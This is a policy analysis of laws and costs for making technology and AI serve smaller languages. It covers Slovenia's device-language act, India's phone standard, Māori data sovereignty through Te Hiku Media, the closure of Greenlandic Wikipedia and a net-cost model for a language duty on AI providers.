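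Between 2013 and 2015, Ofcom measured quality directly by requiring British broadcasters to score samples of their live subtitles for accuracy, speed and delay. University researchers checked the scoring. The broadcasters used the NER method, which counts serious mistakes more heavily than minor ones. Sampling made the work affordable, and the scores let Ofcom compare channels. The exercise did not create a legal minimum, but publishing the results put some pressure on broadcasters with poor subtitles.

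### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive, has required businesses since 28 June 2025 to make certain products and services usable by disabled people. The products include computers, smartphones, cash machines and e-readers. The services include telephone and messaging services, consumer banking, e-books, online shopping, access to television services and parts of passenger transport.

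Chatbots are not on the list. However, if a bank or an online shop uses one to serve consumers, the chatbot is part of a service that the act covers, and the business has to make it accessible. The act should also cover the web pages where a company sells consumers subscriptions to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, because that is online shopping, but it is less clear whether the act covers the chatbot itself. Even if it does, the act is mainly about access. A blind customer must be able to operate the chatbot with a screen reader, but the act sets no minimum for how accurate its answers are, in Irish or any other language.

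A business can leave out a requirement that would impose a disproportionate burden, but it must still meet the rest. The directive sets no fixed threshold. The business compares the net cost of compliance with its total costs and turnover, and weighs that cost against the benefit to disabled people, considering how often they use the service. It must keep a written record of the assessment, and service providers must repeat it at least every five years. Lack of time or knowledge is not a valid reason, and a business that has received outside money to improve accessibility cannot use the exemption. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt from all the requirements.

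A similar test would make a language duty on AI providers much lighter for small firms. At the earlier illustrative cost of $2 million per language, adding one language would take 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion a year and 40% for a start-up with $5 million. But weighing costs against benefits would also favour large languages, because even a rich developer could call the same cost disproportionate for a language with 2,000 speakers. Lawmakers who want to protect such languages would have to name them in the law or pay for the work. They would also need someone to check the assessments, since each business makes the first one itself.

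Each EU country chooses its own enforcement authorities and penalties, and private organisations have applied some of the early pressure. In July 2025 two French disability associations, ApiDV and Droit Pluriel, sent formal notices to the supermarket chains Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, saying that blind customers could not use their online shops properly. They took the companies to court later that year. Associations like these can test a website with a screen reader in an afternoon, but testing medical answers in 24 languages would take far more money and expertise than most of them have.

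## Laws that make phones and software support a language: Slovenia and India

Slovenia requires companies to offer Slovenian on phones and other devices they sell there, and India requires mobile phones to display all 22 of its official languages. These laws are the closest precedents for a language duty on AI developers, because both specify which languages a technology product must support. They are easier to enforce than a caption standard, because an inspector can check whether a phone has Slovenian menus without measuring error rates.

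### How Slovenia came to legislate

Slovenian is the mother tongue of about two million people. Windows and Android had supported it for many years, but Apple's devices had not, even though they supported Croatian and Slovak (The Slovenia Times, *Apple devices can now "speak" Slovenian*). Officials met Apple's representatives and repeatedly appealed to the company, without success (The Slovenia Times, *Apple in the crosshair of proposed Slovenian law*).

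Slovenia's 2004 language law covered only "public use" of Slovenian. *Slovenian menus soon mandatory on consumer devices* (The Slovenia Times) explains that phone and car makers cited this wording to justify leaving the language out of their products. In January 2023 Irena Joveva, a Slovenian member of the European Parliament, wrote an open letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. She asked for Slovenian in the company's operating systems and voice assistant, according to her office's *To the CEO of Apple enable the use of the Slovenian language* (2023). The following month, a committee of the Slovenian parliament unanimously backed her and called for a change in the law.

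Slovenia's culture ministry published a bill on 29 June 2023. Under its main requirement, according to Končan's *Enhancing Language Protection in the Digital Environment*, anyone selling electronic devices to Slovenian consumers would have to let them choose Slovenian and use its script, and the device would have to work as well in Slovenian as in its other languages. The bill called this equal performance functional equivalence, and requiring it would stop a company from translating only the settings menu.

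A company could avoid the duty by proving that the device was not meant for online services, that it was not meant for the mass market, or that the company had less than 10% of the Slovenian market. The 10% limit suited a dispute with Apple, but would have exempted many smaller companies. In a market with 15 car brands of equal size, for example, each would have a share below 7%, so none would have to offer Slovenian. Končan also thought it was unclear whether the exemption would apply to every company below the limit.

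Under the final act, the government instead lists the device categories that must comply, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Slovenia*, an article by two Slovenian lawyers. The article mentions no exemption for small market shares. A list of categories can cover small brands, and the government can extend it to new kinds of device, but companies can't be sure whether their devices must comply until the list is final.

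Parliament passed the act unanimously on 2 April 2024. It redefined public use to include written, spoken or tactile Slovenian in any medium, unless the use is purely private. Manufacturers had 18 months to add Slovenian to operating systems and 30 months to add it to speech interfaces. The amendment took effect in April 2024, according to Fiscal Requirements, so the deadlines were October 2025 and October 2026.

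The new definition should also let inspectors act in areas that the old law treated as private, according to Državni svet's *Mnenje k Predlogu zakona o spremembah in dopolnitvah Zakona o javni rabi* (2024), an opinion by a committee of parliament's upper house. But STA's *Dnevnik hopes there will be enough courage to protect Slovenian* (2023) reported that in July 2023 the newspaper Dnevnik asked whether politicians would have the courage to penalise violators properly.

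### Whether the law caused Apple's decision

Apple released Slovenian menus with its iOS 18 operating system in September 2024, five months after the vote and about 13 months before the deadline. The Slovenia Times wrote that the company "acted only after" parliament passed the law. The timing fits that account, but it also shows that Apple was considering Slovenian much earlier.

| Date | Event |
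|---|---|
| January 2023 | Joveva writes to Tim Cook |
| 27 February 2023 | A parliamentary committee calls for a new law |
| 29 March 2023 | Apple tells Joveva that Slovenian is a priority |
| 29 June 2023 | The culture ministry publishes the bill |
| 2 April 2024 | Parliament passes it |
| By 11 June 2024 | Apple announces Slovenian for iOS 18 |
| September 2024 | Apple releases iOS 18 |
| October 2025 | Deadline for operating systems |

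The vote probably did not prompt Apple to start work. Apple announced the Slovenian version only ten weeks later, and translating and testing an entire operating system normally takes longer than that. Three months before the ministry published the bill, Apple had also told Joveva that Slovenian was a priority.

But Apple already knew that a law was likely. Irena Joveva's office (2023) reports that when the company's representatives met her in Brussels, they knew about the committee's conclusions and the planned revision. They also discussed tougher measures, "legislative and otherwise". *People must always come first* (2023), also from Joveva's office, reports that by May Apple wanted to take part in the public debate on the changes. While the ministry was drafting the bill, the culture minister, Asta Vrečko, told Apple in person that it would be legally required to support Slovenian.

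When Apple made its announcement, Joveva said the effort would not have succeeded without public pressure and the law (Irena Joveva's office, 2024). She had campaigned for the change, so she had a reason to credit them. Still, years of requests had achieved nothing, and Apple's first known assurance came a month after parliament began to act. The prospect of a law probably persuaded Apple to add Slovenian sooner, even if the company would have done so eventually. Similarly, the British mobile operators agreed to extend rural coverage after Ofcom proposed to auction coverage obligations.

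Apple was also easy to persuade. It already maintained its software in dozens of languages, including some with few speakers, and its rivals' support for Slovenian suggested the cost was manageable. Companies might resist a law much more if it required something they had never done or cost them far more per customer.

### Cars and voice assistants

Carmakers are a harder test because each sells relatively few cars in Slovenia. In June 2026 the importer of two Chinese brands, Omoda and Jaecoo, announced that drivers would be able to give voice commands in Slovenian from July, three months before the deadline for speech interfaces. The importer's director, Kristjan Andjelković, expected the two brands to be among the few in the country with full voice control in Slovenian. Žurnal24's *Kitajci v slovenske avtomobile uvajajo veliko novost* reports that other carmakers were ignoring Slovenian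 voice commands because they considered the market too small to justify the cost.

The newspaper describes the two brands' spending as an investment in the millions. They had sold just over 1,000 cars in Slovenia in nine months, so even €1 million would come to nearly €1,000 per car, although that figure will fall as they sell more. The importer was promoting a new car at the time and had a reason to make the investment sound large, but the example shows why a fixed language cost can deter a small company even when its customers can afford a new car.

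If most carmakers still did not support Slovenian voice commands that summer, they expected to be left off the government's list, planned a late update or did not fear the penalties. Apple and the two Chinese brands acted before their deadlines, so their decisions provide little evidence of what inspectors would do to a company that missed one.

Voice control can also be available but work poorly. The German motoring club ADAC tested it in 40 cars and found it excellent for navigation but unreliable for lights, wipers and hazard lights, according to Žurnal24's *Veliki primerjalni test, ali vas sodobni avti sploh razumejo*. A car whose voice control is equally bad at switching on the wipers in German and Slovenian could still comply with Slovenia's rule, and it could also meet a standard based on a parity ratio.

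An equality rule also has no effect on a feature that a company withholds from speakers of every language in a market. In 2024 Slovenian officials said that a virtual assistant in Slovenian should be available soon. SmartArena's *Siri AI pribúda v ďalších jazykoch, v EÚ však stále chýba* reports that Apple extended its new assistant, Siri AI, to French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October 2026. Slovenian was not among the added languages, but Apple did not offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union in any language, so a Slovenian speaker there was no worse off than a French speaker with the same phone.

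### Why streaming services escaped

Much of the public debate in Slovenia had been about Netflix and Disney+, which often lacked Slovenian subtitles. Joveva had written to them and to Amazon Prime in September 2022, four months before her letter to Apple. Yet parliament left foreign streaming services out of the law. Under the EU's country-of-origin principle, a streaming company follows the media rules of the member state where it is established, so Slovenia could not impose a language rule on companies based in other member states.

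The act does place a duty on online services based in Slovenia. Under the 2023 bill, a local service could avoid this duty if more than 90% of its revenue or visitors came from abroad. The bill only encouraged foreign services to use Slovenian. As a result, a small Ljubljana company has a legal duty that Netflix does not, although Netflix could afford it far more easily. The burden on the local company is probably light, since most of its customers speak Slovenian.

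Joveva expected the next revision of the EU's audiovisual media directive to deal with streaming. Lenart Kučić, an adviser to the culture minister, hoped that informal pressure would help sooner, because each company that offers Slovenian makes the others look worse.

Like Netflix, the provider of an AI chatbot can serve Slovenian users from Ireland or the United States without selling them a device. The Slovenian law can probably be applied to an assistant built into a phone or car, if the government lists that type of device, but it would be much harder to apply to the same model on a foreign website. To cover both, a country would need a rule based on where the customers are, and an EU member would probably need European legislation.

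### India's standard for mobile phones

India's approach was more technical. In 2016, the Bureau of Indian Standards, a government body, published IS 16333 (Part 3), a standard for Indian languages on mobile phones. The standard requires phones to display text in all 22 languages listed in the constitution and to let users type in English, Hindi and at least one other official Indian language.

The display requirement is broader than the typing requirement because it is easier to meet. Many of the 22 languages share a script, so one font can serve several of them. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, for example, all use Devanagari. A keyboard needs more work because each language has its own letters and spelling habits. The standard therefore ensures that Santali speakers can read a message in their language, but not that they can type a reply. Neither requirement covers menus, so a manufacturer could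 leave them in English.

The government made the standard compulsory through its registration scheme for electronic goods, which works as follows.

1. The manufacturer sends a sample to a laboratory in India that the Bureau recognises.
2. The laboratory checks the phone against the standard and writes a report.
3. The manufacturer submits the report and declares that its phones comply.
4. The Bureau issues a registration number, which the manufacturer must display on the product. Selling unregistered phones is illegal.
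5. The Bureau can later take phones from the market and test them again.

This is stronger than self-certification, because an independent laboratory has to confirm the manufacturer's claim before anyone can buy the phone. India can enforce the test because phones are physical goods that pass through factories, customs and shops. The test works well for a phone whose fonts stay the same after sale, but an AI developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and a laboratory report on the old model would be little evidence of how well the new one supports a language.

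Even fonts need testing, because a phone can contain every character of an Indian script and still show a word incorrectly. In Devanagari, the sign for a short "i" is pronounced after its consonant but written before it, and some consonants merge into new shapes. The correct form is known in advance, so a laboratory can compare the screen with a reference image and pass or fail the phone.

Manufacturers objected to the cost, and the government postponed the original July 2017 date twice. The objection was strongest for basic phones, which had little memory and very small profit margins. If fonts, keyboards and testing added 50 cents to the cost of each phone, that would be 0.1% of the price of a $500 smartphone but 5% of the price of a $10 basic phone. Buyers of basic phones may most need Indian languages, so the duty could have both helped them and cost them the most. The delay gave manufacturers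 time to redesign these models.

The government has also adjusted the duty. It excluded watches in 2019, sensibly, since few people would want to type in three languages on such a small screen. The Bureau revised the standard in 2022 and 2025. By contrast, the FCC kept its unused ASCII requirement for relay services for 35 years.

It is hard to say whether the standard led more people to use Indian languages. Use was already growing quickly before the duty began. KPMG and Google estimated in 2017 that the number of people using the internet in Indian languages rose from 42 million in 2011 to 234 million in 2016. Mobile data became far cheaper after a new operator, Reliance Jio, launched in September 2016, which brought many more people online whatever languages their phones supported. Many smartphones could also already display the main Indian scripts. The standard probably made the most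 difference on basic phones and for smaller languages. Measuring that effect would require comparing messages sent in, say, Santali from similar phones made before and after the rule.

### Quebec and Ukraine

Quebec has a much weaker duty for software. Section 52.1 of its Charter of the French Language requires computer programs, including games and operating systems, to be available in French unless no French version exists, so companies do not have to create one. If a company has translated a program for customers in France, it must also offer that version in Quebec, with technical features at least as good as those of the other versions.

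This avoids forcing a small developer to pay for a translation, and it works reasonably well for French because France is a large market. It would do little for Igbo or Slovenian, which have no larger market elsewhere where sales could cover the cost of the first version. Quebec also lets a company charge more for the French version if it costs more to produce or distribute. A similar exception in an AI law would let developers pass the token premium on to users.

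Ukraine's 2019 state language law is closer to Slovenia's than to Quebec's. Since July 2022 it has required software sold in the country to have a Ukrainian interface with at least as much content as the versions in other languages. Companies cannot avoid this requirement by leaving a program untranslated, as they can in Quebec.

| Place | What the company must provide | Must it create something new? |
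|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Menus and voice control equivalent to those in other languages | Yes, on listed devices |
| India | Display of 22 languages, typing in three | Yes |
| Quebec | The French version of a program | No |
| Ukraine | A Ukrainian interface as complete as the others | Yes |

### Presence and quality

Regulators can enforce these duties cheaply because most of them only require checking whether a feature is present. An inspector in Ljubljana can buy a phone, open its settings and look for Slovenian. Two inspectors will reach the same conclusion, and the manufacturer can make the same check before selling the phone. The result for one phone is also good evidence about every other phone of that model with the same software. In court, the parties would have little to dispute except whether the law covers the device.

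The quality of an AI answer is a matter of degree. It varies with the question, the wording and the version of the model, and even the same question can get answers of different quality on the same day. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in 50, an inspector who asks ten questions has an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.98 to the power of ten). The inspector also has to know the language and the medicine well enough to recognise a bad answer.

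Quality matters even under Slovenia's law when a device speaks. Before the vote, the upper-house committee described how blind people had lost the use of e-Bralec, a Slovenian speech synthesiser that reads on-screen text aloud, on their phones. Slovenian institutes and companies had built it with EU money, and their contract required them to maintain it for three years. The association of the blind asked the culture ministry to pay for maintenance after 2018, but the ministry did not respond. Android and iOS updates then stopped e-Bralec from working, and its users had to switch to a foreign synthesiser that was much harder to understand.

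Those phones still had a Slovenian voice, so an inspector checking only for its presence would have found nothing wrong. The committee warned that functional equivalence would not exist if Slovenia left speech synthesis to foreign device makers. It wanted the state budget to pay for maintaining language technology as well as developing it, and the law to name braille. The wider definition that parliament passed covers tactile use of Slovenian, but the wording reported by The Slovenia Times does not mention braille. The case also shows that a company or government can meet a language duty when inspected but stop meeting it after later software updates.

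A rule that an AI model must "support" Hausa would be even weaker, because nearly any model will produce Hausa text on request, including small models that gave dangerous medical advice. The owner of a phone without Slovenian menus can at least see the problem and complain.

Lawmakers could still use presence rules for the parts of an AI product that resemble a phone menu. They could require an app to offer its settings, safety warnings, voice input and complaint form in a listed language, and to show a working local emergency number. An inspector could check most of these features as easily as a phone's menus, but would need a separate test for the safety of the app's medical advice.

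## Communities that want control over their own language data

A duty to serve is based on the assumption that neglected groups want tech companies to serve them. That was true in Slovenia, where politicians had asked Apple for years to add their language. Many speakers of Indigenous languages also want AI in their language, but some object when large companies build it from recordings and texts that their communities never agreed to share. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition instead and kept control of the data.

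### How Te Hiku built its speech recognition

Te Hiku belongs to five tribes and began as a radio station in 1990. Its archive includes recordings of elders who learned Māori at home, and few such speakers remain. New Zealand's schools once shamed and beat children for speaking the language, and the share of Māori who spoke it later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).

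In 2016 Te Hiku began a project to interview native speakers in their 90s and show a transcript beside each interview. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe it by ear. Software could transcribe the interviews, but training it required transcribed speech, which Te Hiku lacked. However, many learners who could not transcribe an elder could read a sentence aloud. Te Hiku wrote sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had recorded 310 hours of speech, or roughly seven minutes each.

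The prize came to $16 per hour of speech, so money was probably not the main reason people took part. One participant, who recorded 4,000 phrases, recalled that Te Hiku promised to act as a guardian and told people "you still own your audio". An outside company might have had to pay far more, or might have found few volunteers at any price.

Te Hiku's first model was 86% accurate. A later one reached 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026). *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. These figures all appear to be Te Hiku's own and probably come from different tests.

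Te Hiku does not release a model just because its error rate has improved. In the Far North, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (listen) sounds like "hakarongo". One new model had a lower error rate than its predecessor but had started mis-transcribing this accent, writing *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which means nothing. Te Hiku's language specialists noticed and held the model back. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the problem, and fixed it by adding about 90 hours of speech with many regional accents and over 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English.

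A developer that looked only at the error rate would have released the faulty model. This is good evidence that people who know the dialect must take part in testing, though they could do so without controlling the data.

### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that a people should decide who collects, keeps and uses data about them, including recordings of their language. Ordinary privacy law protects individuals, but Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that data sovereignty concerns the rights of groups. For example, someone who uploads a family tree also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it.

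The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. They respond to the open-data movement, which tries to make data easy to find and reuse. The letters stand for four principles:

- Collective benefit means that the community gains from the use of its data.
- Authority to control means that the community decides who may use the data and for what.
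- Responsibility means that whoever uses the data must show how the work supports the community.
- Ethics means that the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned.

A company could pay Māori speakers well for recordings and still breach the second principle by using the recordings in any product it liked. The principles are not law, so a community that wants to enforce them needs a contract or a statute.

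Te Hiku uses a contract it calls a kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), the licence makes Te Hiku the guardian of the data, not its owner, and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. Anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign an agreement not to use them for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text and speech. Users remain guardians of the data they submit.

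Te Hiku will not hand its recordings to companies, partly because of the language's history. When Duolingo, the language-learning company, sought Māori speakers' data, Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona compared it to "taking our land and selling it back to us". Another reason is economic. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* argues that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from freely available data and tools. A large developer could use an open collection of Māori speech within days, while a tribal radio station might need years to find the engineers. Te Hiku has itself benefited from openness, having started with Mozilla's open-source software, but it declines to make its data open.

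The data licence is a contract, so it binds only those who sign it. By 2022 no other organisation had used it, and it was unclear whether a court would enforce it. New Zealand has no data sovereignty law for Māori, and its Privacy Act does not recognise group privacy.

### The objection to Whisper

OpenAI showed the limits of such a licence in September 2022, when it released Whisper, a speech recognition model. The company had collected 680,000 hours of online recordings to train it, and 1,381 of those hours were in Māori (Chandran, 2023). The Māori audio was 0.2% of the total but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in their competition.

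Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, called a single model for many languages ground-breaking. But they asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, and who had given it the right to build a model from that data and release it to everyone (quoted in Willison, 2023). In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed retraining Whisper without Māori. Even if OpenAI had agreed, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

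Te Hiku has withheld its archive, but other companies now sell Māori transcription. ElevenLabs advertises a word error rate of 3.1% in its *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*. The figure comes from FLEURS, a public test whose Indigenous data Mahelona and colleagues also questioned, and it cannot be compared with the 10% on Te Hiku's own test.

### Māori who want the service now

Māori disagree about how to respond. Ngahiwi Apanui, who heads the Māori Language Commission, tells people who fear AI that it is too late to stop it, because AI already translates Māori (Te Ao Māori News, *Te Wiki o Te Reo Māori*, 2025). Gianna Leoni, a co-author of the criticism of Whisper, wants the data to stay in New Zealand and away from foreign companies, and the technologist Amber Craig agrees that data should stay with Māori (Hill, 2026). Another Māori technology leader, Dan Te Whenua Walker, puts more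 emphasis on Māori helping to shape AI instead of only using it (Tukaki, 2026).

Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Māori data, sees merit in both community control of language data and AI services that support the language. In the New Straits Times in 2023, he compared data to land and natural resources. Two years later, he said that companies already had the language and that no one person could own it. He also said that young people barely used Māori on social media until the platforms supported it, and then its use grew. If the same happens with AI, delaying service until there is a perfect agreement could leave Māori with fewer future speakers.

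Lee Palamo, a designer who is still learning Māori, is building a chatbot for people who are shy about practising aloud. She started with her own tribe's dialect and had 20 people test the chatbot. Her project suggests that people can want AI soon and want their own community to guide it.

Most communities would find it harder to build their own tools than Māori did. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, and Te Hiku received public grants. The Makah language of the American Pacific Northwest has only around a dozen speakers. But communities can share some of the work. A researcher in the Cook Islands used Te Hiku's Māori data as a base and reached about 70% accuracy in a related language with only tens of hours of recordings.

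### New Zealand's guidance for public agencies

The New Zealand government's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (February 2025) includes a section on *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI*. The section calls human oversight essential for culturally appropriate decisions. It also tells agencies to ask AI providers which countries they store and process data in, because the laws of those countries may apply. For example, an agency that sends Māori health records to an American data centre may expose them to American law.

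The guidance lists a Māori Data Governance Model, designed by Māori experts, only as recommended reading. In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for tribal leaders, published its own AI framework and urged agencies to adopt it, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025). None of these documents gives a tribe a veto over how a company trains a model.

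Health New Zealand warns that generative AI may not support Māori adequately and bars staff from using it for clinical decisions or personal advice to patients, according to Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI*.

### Why Wikipedia's Greenlandic edition closed

Bad output can harm a language even if nobody took data without consent. On 12 September 2025, Wikipedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had pasted in machine translations that were often nonsense, and the one active administrator had to find and delete them. The committee decided to move what was worth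 keeping to a site where volunteers can develop new editions.

Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic only to people who could not read the language. The Greenlandic edition would still have counted as a success on a list of supported languages.

Such text can also make later models worse:

1. Someone who does not speak the language publishes a machine translation.
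2. Developers collect it for training, because small languages have little other text online.
3. The next model learns the mistakes as if they were correct.
4. Other people use that model to publish more text.

Small languages are much more exposed to this than English. If developers can find 1,000 human-written pages in a language, adding 500 machine-made pages makes a third of the text machine-made. If they add 500 machine-made pages to a million English ones, the share is only 0.05%. To filter out the bad pages, developers would need someone who reads the language. The committee warned of harm to Greenlandic in its decision but did not measure it, so the size of the effect on later models is uncertain.

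Some Greenlanders have adopted machine translation. The newspaper Sermitsiaq, which has published every article in Danish and Greenlandic since 1958, had a company build a translator for it. The tool worked well and the paper kept all its translators, according to Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024). The newspaper's staff can correct the output before publication, whereas Wikipedia's Greenlandic edition had few people who could do this.

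### Whether a quality mandate would encourage taking data

Suppose a law requires AI developers to reach a certain quality in a small language within 18 months or pay a $3 million fine. Collecting recordings from the web would cost a developer $200,000, while an agreement with the community would cost $1 million and might take years to negotiate. The developer will use the web recordings without the community's agreement. A stricter standard makes this problem worse because it usually requires more data.

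This is a serious objection to a mandate that does not require consent. But OpenAI collected Māori speech without any mandate, so rejecting the mandate would not protect communities either. If the law also required consent, the same fine would strengthen the community's bargaining position, since the developer would be willing to pay up to $3 million for an agreement. If a community refused a reasonable offer, the law would have to excuse the developer, because otherwise the community could make compliance impossible.

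Lawmakers could apply the duty only where a community asks for it, much as Chile's payphone fund relied on requests from municipalities and neighbourhood groups. But it is hard to decide who may ask. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but 84% of their members live outside the Far North. Te Taka Keegan, who worked on a synthetic Māori voice, is discussing its guardianship with three other tribes. The Language Commission might approve even if all of them refused, and any refusal would also bind speakers who want the service. For a language as widespread as Hausa, no single body could plausibly decide. A request rule therefore suits Indigenous peoples with recognised representatives better than large neglected languages.

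Regulators could require developers to pay communities for recordings. This would help address the complaint that companies take all the profit, but a single payment would not give the community control over later uses. A licence that covers one product and expires after a few years would give it more control. Mozilla, whose Common Voice project collects donated recordings, has explored a licence that gives language communities more say.

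**Withholding languages that are not ready.** A law could forbid developers to offer a language until the product passes a test. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs New Zealand's sign language board, warns that AI signing poses a very high risk in health care and in court (Dalton-Reedy, 2026). A ban in those settings would be easier to justify than a general one, which would also take rough translations away from people who have nothing better. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that more than 6,000 of the world's languages lack support in mainstream devices and software, so their speakers can produce little of the data that would improve the service. Lawmakers could also treat translation into a language differently from translation out of it, because a bad translation from Greenlandic into English may mislead a reader but does not add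 incorrect Greenlandic to the web.

Te Hiku's leaders accept that they will eventually need large companies to bring Māori voice assistants to ordinary phones. Regulators could help by requiring phone makers to let users choose between the built-in speech recognition and a community's own. Te Hiku would still keep its archive of recordings in Kaitaia.

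## What a duty on AI providers would cost and who would pay

A language duty would require developers to pay communities for recordings, pay people to write tests and mark answers, and add computing power as new users arrived. Some of those users would bring in revenue. European telecommunications law has a method for weighing such costs against revenue, which regulators could adapt to AI.

### The net cost method

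The net cost of a duty is its cost to the provider minus the revenue and other benefits of serving the customers it covers. Under the European Union's 2018 directive, a telecommunications company does not automatically receive compensation for this cost.

1. The company asks for compensation, and the regulator considers whether the duty may be an unfair burden.
2. The regulator compares the company's costs and revenue under the duty with what they would be without it. It looks for the costs that the company would have avoided if it had been free to choose.
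3. The regulator subtracts other benefits, including intangible ones such as a better reputation.
4. The regulator or an independent body checks the company's accounts, and the public can see the results.
5. If the burden is unfair, the country pays the net cost from public funds, shares it among telecommunications companies, or does both.

Suppose a village payphone costs €1,000 a year to run, earns €600 from calls and gives the company €50 worth of advertising. If the company installed it only because of a legal duty, the net cost is €350.

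For AI, the comparison in step 2 would exclude most of a developer's spending. A developer would train its main model with or without the duty, so none of that cost would count towards serving Dholuo, a language of western Kenya. The developer also couldn't claim for language work it had already chosen to do. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes an example of such work, a free collection of more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages that the company and its African partners made without a legal duty.

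A regulator would still depend on developers for cost figures, as India's telecommunications department depended on BSNL. The directive allows regulators to use the price set when companies compete for the duty instead. It sets no numerical threshold for an unfair burden, so a large company could bear a net cost and receive no compensation.

### A language with five million speakers

The following example covers one developer and one language, at African wages. Prices come from published figures where those exist, but the amounts of work and use are mostly assumptions.

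- **Speech recordings.** Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026), in *AfriVoices-KE*, aimed for 750 hours of Dholuo, which has 4.2 million speakers. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports a $2.2 million grant for 9,000 hours in 18 languages, or about $244 an hour. At that rate, 750 hours cost $183,000. The true cost may be higher, because Meta also contributed to the project, according to The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025).
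- **Text and training.** HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) describes grants of up to $250,000 and cloud computing credits of up to $400,000 for each project. The example uses both maximums.
- **Building a test.** The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) lists a $249,400 grant for a speech recognition benchmark. The benchmark covers several African languages, so this is probably too high for one.
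- **Expert evaluation.** Assume that two people mark each of 3,000 answers and spend ten minutes on each, which takes 1,000 hours. Wanzare and colleagues paid people $27 an hour to review transcripts. Doubling that rate for doctors and teachers gives $54,000 for each new version of the model. With four versions a year, the cost is $216,000.
- **Safety testing.** Assume half as many hours at the same rate.
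- **Computing.** Assume that 5% of speakers become new users and send 20 messages a month, with 200 words in each message and each answer. At the June 2026 list prices for GPT-5 that Somide used, this would cost $183,000 a year in English. A token premium like that of Yoruba adds $156,000.
- **Revenue and other benefits.** Assume that one new user in 50 pays $5 a month, and that reputation and useful data are worth another $100,000. Assume also that the developer would have spent $100,000 on the language anyway.

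The table spreads the one-off costs (recordings, text, training and building the test) over three years. It also applies the method to a language with 50,000 speakers, which the next subsection explains.

| Yearly amount | 5 million speakers | 50,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recordings | $61,000 | $9,000 |
| Text collection | $83,000 | $83,000 |
| Training | $133,000 | $133,000 |
| Building a test | $83,000 | $83,000 |
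| Expert evaluation | $216,000 | $216,000 |
| Safety testing | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| Computing, at English token counts | $183,000 | $2,000 |
| Extra computing from the token premium | $156,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$1,023,000** | **$636,000** |
| Spending that would have happened anyway | −$100,000 | $0 |
| Revenue | −$300,000 | −$3,000 |
| Other benefits | −$100,000 | −$1,000 |
| **Net cost** | **$523,000** | **$632,000** |
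| **Net cost per speaker** | **$0.10** | **$12.64** |

The costs that do not depend on use come to about $2.05 million over three years, close to the illustrative $2 million in earlier sections. Testing and marking make up 60% of this $2.05 million.

The token premium matters more than its size in the table suggests, because it turns the developer's average gain on a new user into a loss. Each new user brings in an average of $1.20 a year. At English token counts, computing for that user would cost 73 cents, and the developer would gain 47 cents. With the premium, computing costs $1.36, and the developer loses 16 cents. These costs are based on list prices, which include the developer's profit, so the real computing cost is lower, and a regulator would have to find out by how much.

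The result is also sensitive to revenue. If 5.5% of the new users paid instead of 2%, the net cost would disappear.

Transcription is the most uncertain part of the data cost. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) had ten people correct machine transcripts of 53 hours of Bambara speech for *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*. Each hour of speech took 36 hours of work at home, or 30 under supervision in an office. Professional transcription of English usually takes three to six hours per hour of speech. Few people write Bambara regularly, and most of the transcribers had studied its written form for less than three years.

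Wanzare and colleagues paid transcribers about $38 an hour but do not say whether that means an hour of audio or an hour of work. Transcribing the roughly 560 hours of unscripted speech in the example would cost about $21,000 if the rate is per hour of audio, and about $640,000 if it is per hour of work at the Bambara pace. The lower figure is more plausible, because the higher one would use more than a quarter of the 18-language grant on a single language. But a developer that had to pay professional wages for slow transcription could easily spend several times the $183,000 in the example.

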